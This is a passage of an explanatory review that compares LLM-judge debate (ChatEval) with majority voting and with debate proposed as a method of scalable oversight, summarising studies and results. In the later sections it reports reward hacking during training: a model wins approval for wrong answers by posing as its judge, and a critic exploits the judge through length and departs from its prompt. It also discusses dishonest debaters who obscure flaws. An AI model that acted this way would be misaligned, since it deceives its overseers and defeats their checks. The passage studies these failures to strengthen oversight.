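If the benefit of debate comes from having several opinions, a vote should provide it with less computation. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three different models that judged independently and then pooled their verdicts. On hard pairs, the stronger panel had an order inconsistency of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member. The weaker panel scored 0.400, compared with 0.415 for its best member. These gains are small, but they are over the best single model in each panel, whereas ChatEval did worse than a single copy of its own model when that copy explained its verdicts.

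A vote can only correct mistakes that the voters do not share. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, express this with a formula for K judges who each err with probability ε. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the pooled error is

ε(1 − ε) / K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 93%. Correlated errors may be why ChatEval's ensemble gained so little, since all its verdicts came from one model at temperature 0 with different role descriptions.

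Laddha and colleagues found the same limit with different models. They tested how well 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, could judge whether a solution to a problem was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues found that debate did worse than voting. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Every debate ended less accurate than its strongest member working alone, by 0.77 points for the best debate among copies of one model and 3.29 points for the best debate among different models. They limit this finding to right-or-wrong verdicts and the one debate procedure they used. Their judges also had a reference answer to check against, which left them less to discuss than if they had been judging two pages of advice.

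### Can discussion add anything to a vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. They assume that each model assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the model adds one unit of weight for every answer it has just received.

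Suppose five models each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. In a round where every model receives all five answers, an average of three will be right and two wrong. This raises each model's expected weights to 6 and 4, which still gives a 60% chance of being right. A single debate may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average chance of being right stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. A majority vote among the same five models before any discussion would be right 68% of the time.

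In experiments with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, voting did come out ahead on average:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The models' average accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

The weakness of this argument is that its theory considers only the models' answers, so sound and bad reasoning carry the same weight. The case for ChatEval depends on a referee noticing something the others missed and convincing them of it. If good reasoning persuades more often than bad reasoning, the average no longer stays constant. Choi, Zhu and Li show how much this could matter by keeping each model's answer unchanged once it was correct, which raised accuracy well above the vote. This is impossible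 in practice because it requires knowing the right answer.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion for judges. They prove, within their model of debate, that discussion increases correctness compared with an ensemble whose members do not interact, and they note that a majority vote can fail even when some judges are right. They also monitor the debate for stability to save computation. The two theorems can both be valid only because they rest on different assumptions about how models influence each other, so which one applies depends on how real referees behave.

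Choi, Zhu and Li's results on debate versus voting are less one-sided than their averages suggest. In one of their seven benchmarks, models pick which of two replies people preferred, which is close to ChatEval's task. On that benchmark, Llama scored 49.7% by voting and up to 54.0% by debating, and Qwen scored 48.7% by voting and up to 50.7% by debating. This is weak evidence for debate, because all of these scores are close to what guessing would give and the debate scores are the best of nine settings.

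Choi, Zhu and Li also gave the models different personas, as ChatEval does. With personas, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. On grade-school maths problems, the vote scored higher, 93.7% to 89.0%.

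## How ChatEval differs from debate as a means of overseeing AI

In AI safety research, "debate" usually means a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, rather than a method like ChatEval. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. If the raters miss a subtle flaw in a proof or a long program, training rewards the model for the flawed answer.

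In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain how this problem arises. People can show a machine how to do some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate a backflip for an oddly built robot, but they can recognise a good one. With harder tasks, they may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one even after hearing it explained. The paper proposes debate for these harder tasks.

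### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other loses. Developers would train the systems on these results by having them play against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go. Once trained, a system could answer questions without a debate.

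The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs only one line of objections that ends in something the judge can assess, not a list of everything good and bad about both places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up defending Alaska.

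Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone. If a model supplies a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. With a long enough debate, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

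Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. They soon reach a claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 steps.

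The argument assumes optimal play, meaning Bob always finds the false part if there is one, and a judge who gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies and that experiments are needed to show whether debate works with real people and models.

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent cannot locate the error, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, splits the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is too high or too low. If neither can find an error, the estimator wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover.

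Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average while using not much more computation than a dishonest prover. But an honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, so the judge will reject some true claims. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this condition incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

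### The two designs compared

| | Oversight debate (2018 proposal) | ChatEval |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two systems trained against each other | Two or more copies of one model, with different personas |
| Sides | Each debater chooses an answer and defends it | Referees have no side and can change their minds |
| Reward | Winning the judge's verdict | None |
| Who decides | A person, or a model in that person's place | The referees, by vote or average |
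| Knowledge | Debaters may know far more than the judge | All referees see the same texts |
| When it runs | During training | Whenever there is a text to judge |

In ChatEval, the referees who debate also do the judging. Bob could change his mind in the debate about stress, but a debater in an oversight debate who gave up a position like that would lose. The 2018 proposal lets both debaters defend the same answer, but most experiments assign them opposite answers, so one debater has to argue for something false.

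The two methods also have separate origins, and Chan and colleagues do not cite the 2018 proposal in the ICLR version of their paper.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judge weaker by hiding information. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, Khan and colleagues tested consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

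| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then selected the arguments most likely to persuade a judge. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, which is encouraging for a method that trains debaters to win. The result depends on the verified quotations, though. Without them, a debater could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have noticed.

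In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge that is less capable than the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued and four models judged, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate led to better judgments than consultancy, but the results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B worse.

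Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse on these questions when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Of these conditions, the debate setup is the most similar to ChatEval. Kenton and colleagues mention ChatEval only as an example of debate used for purposes other than oversight.

Both of these experiments prompted models to debate without training them to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the basic version, the model wrote solutions and was rewarded when the judge approved them. It soon learned to get approval for wrong answers, a form of reward hacking, often by adding text made to look like the judge's own comments.

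In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued against the solution. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. This difference matters more than the gap in peak accuracy because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

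The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. In one version, its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. ChatEval also assigns its personas through prompts, but no reward trains the referees to depart from them. The referees' behavior is therefore a poor guide to how debaters trained to win would behave.

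### What ChatEval can show about oversight

In the main experiments by Chan and colleagues, the judge was at least as capable as the systems it judged. GPT-4 was more capable than either Vicuna-13B or ChatGPT, and when ChatGPT was the judge, one of the two answers always came from ChatGPT itself.

In an appendix, Chan and colleagues tested two open models with about seven billion parameters on the FairEval set, which is the closest they came to testing a weak judge. Debate raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 45.0% to 52.3%, or about six of the 80 questions, and its kappa from 0.12 to 0.19. Llama2-Chat-7B's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 40.0%, or two questions, and its kappa of 0.05 was still barely better than chance. The appendix doesn't compare debate with an ensemble. These referees also debated only copies of themselves, whereas in an oversight debate stronger models help a weak judge.

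That difference may matter a great deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a second copy argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker judge saw everything, as ChatEval's referees do. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the solver alone. The critic made no difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and ChatEval's referees are similarly matched.

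In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, also checked the solution less often when it could read a critic's opinion. It checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, depending on the format, and in 16–31% with one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to ChatEval by having panels of models discuss their verdicts. Each judge first read a debate about a scientific or technical claim. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

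The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give each judge a right or wrong belief about the topic, and ordinary disagreements may turn out differently. Chan and colleagues left mixed groups of models to future work.

Another obstacle is that ChatEval tries to match human preference. This is a reasonable goal for advice about stress, where readers' opinions are much of what matters. But oversight is needed most where people are wrong, and there a judge loses a point for noticing an error they missed. Carro and colleagues also tested people, choosing the groups so that about half held a mistaken belief about the topic. Before reading a debate, participants picked the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time, so a judge that was always right would have scored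 41.3% if their choices had served as the labels. After reading the debate, participants were right 57.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues could measure this improvement only because they had decided in advance which statements were true.

ChatEval is still relevant to oversight in some ways, because a second reader can notice a flaw that the first one missed, and checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. A long exchange doesn't seem necessary, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement gave almost all of the benefit.

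The models also don't always have to be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step before a separate judge decided. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with adversarial debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

ChatEval also produces a transcript that people can inspect. Anyone who reads the tektite debate can see that the verdict depends on Alice's claim about the Chicxulub impact and check that claim, which they couldn't do from a pair of scores alone. In the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues also used transcripts to discover that the solver was posing as the judge.
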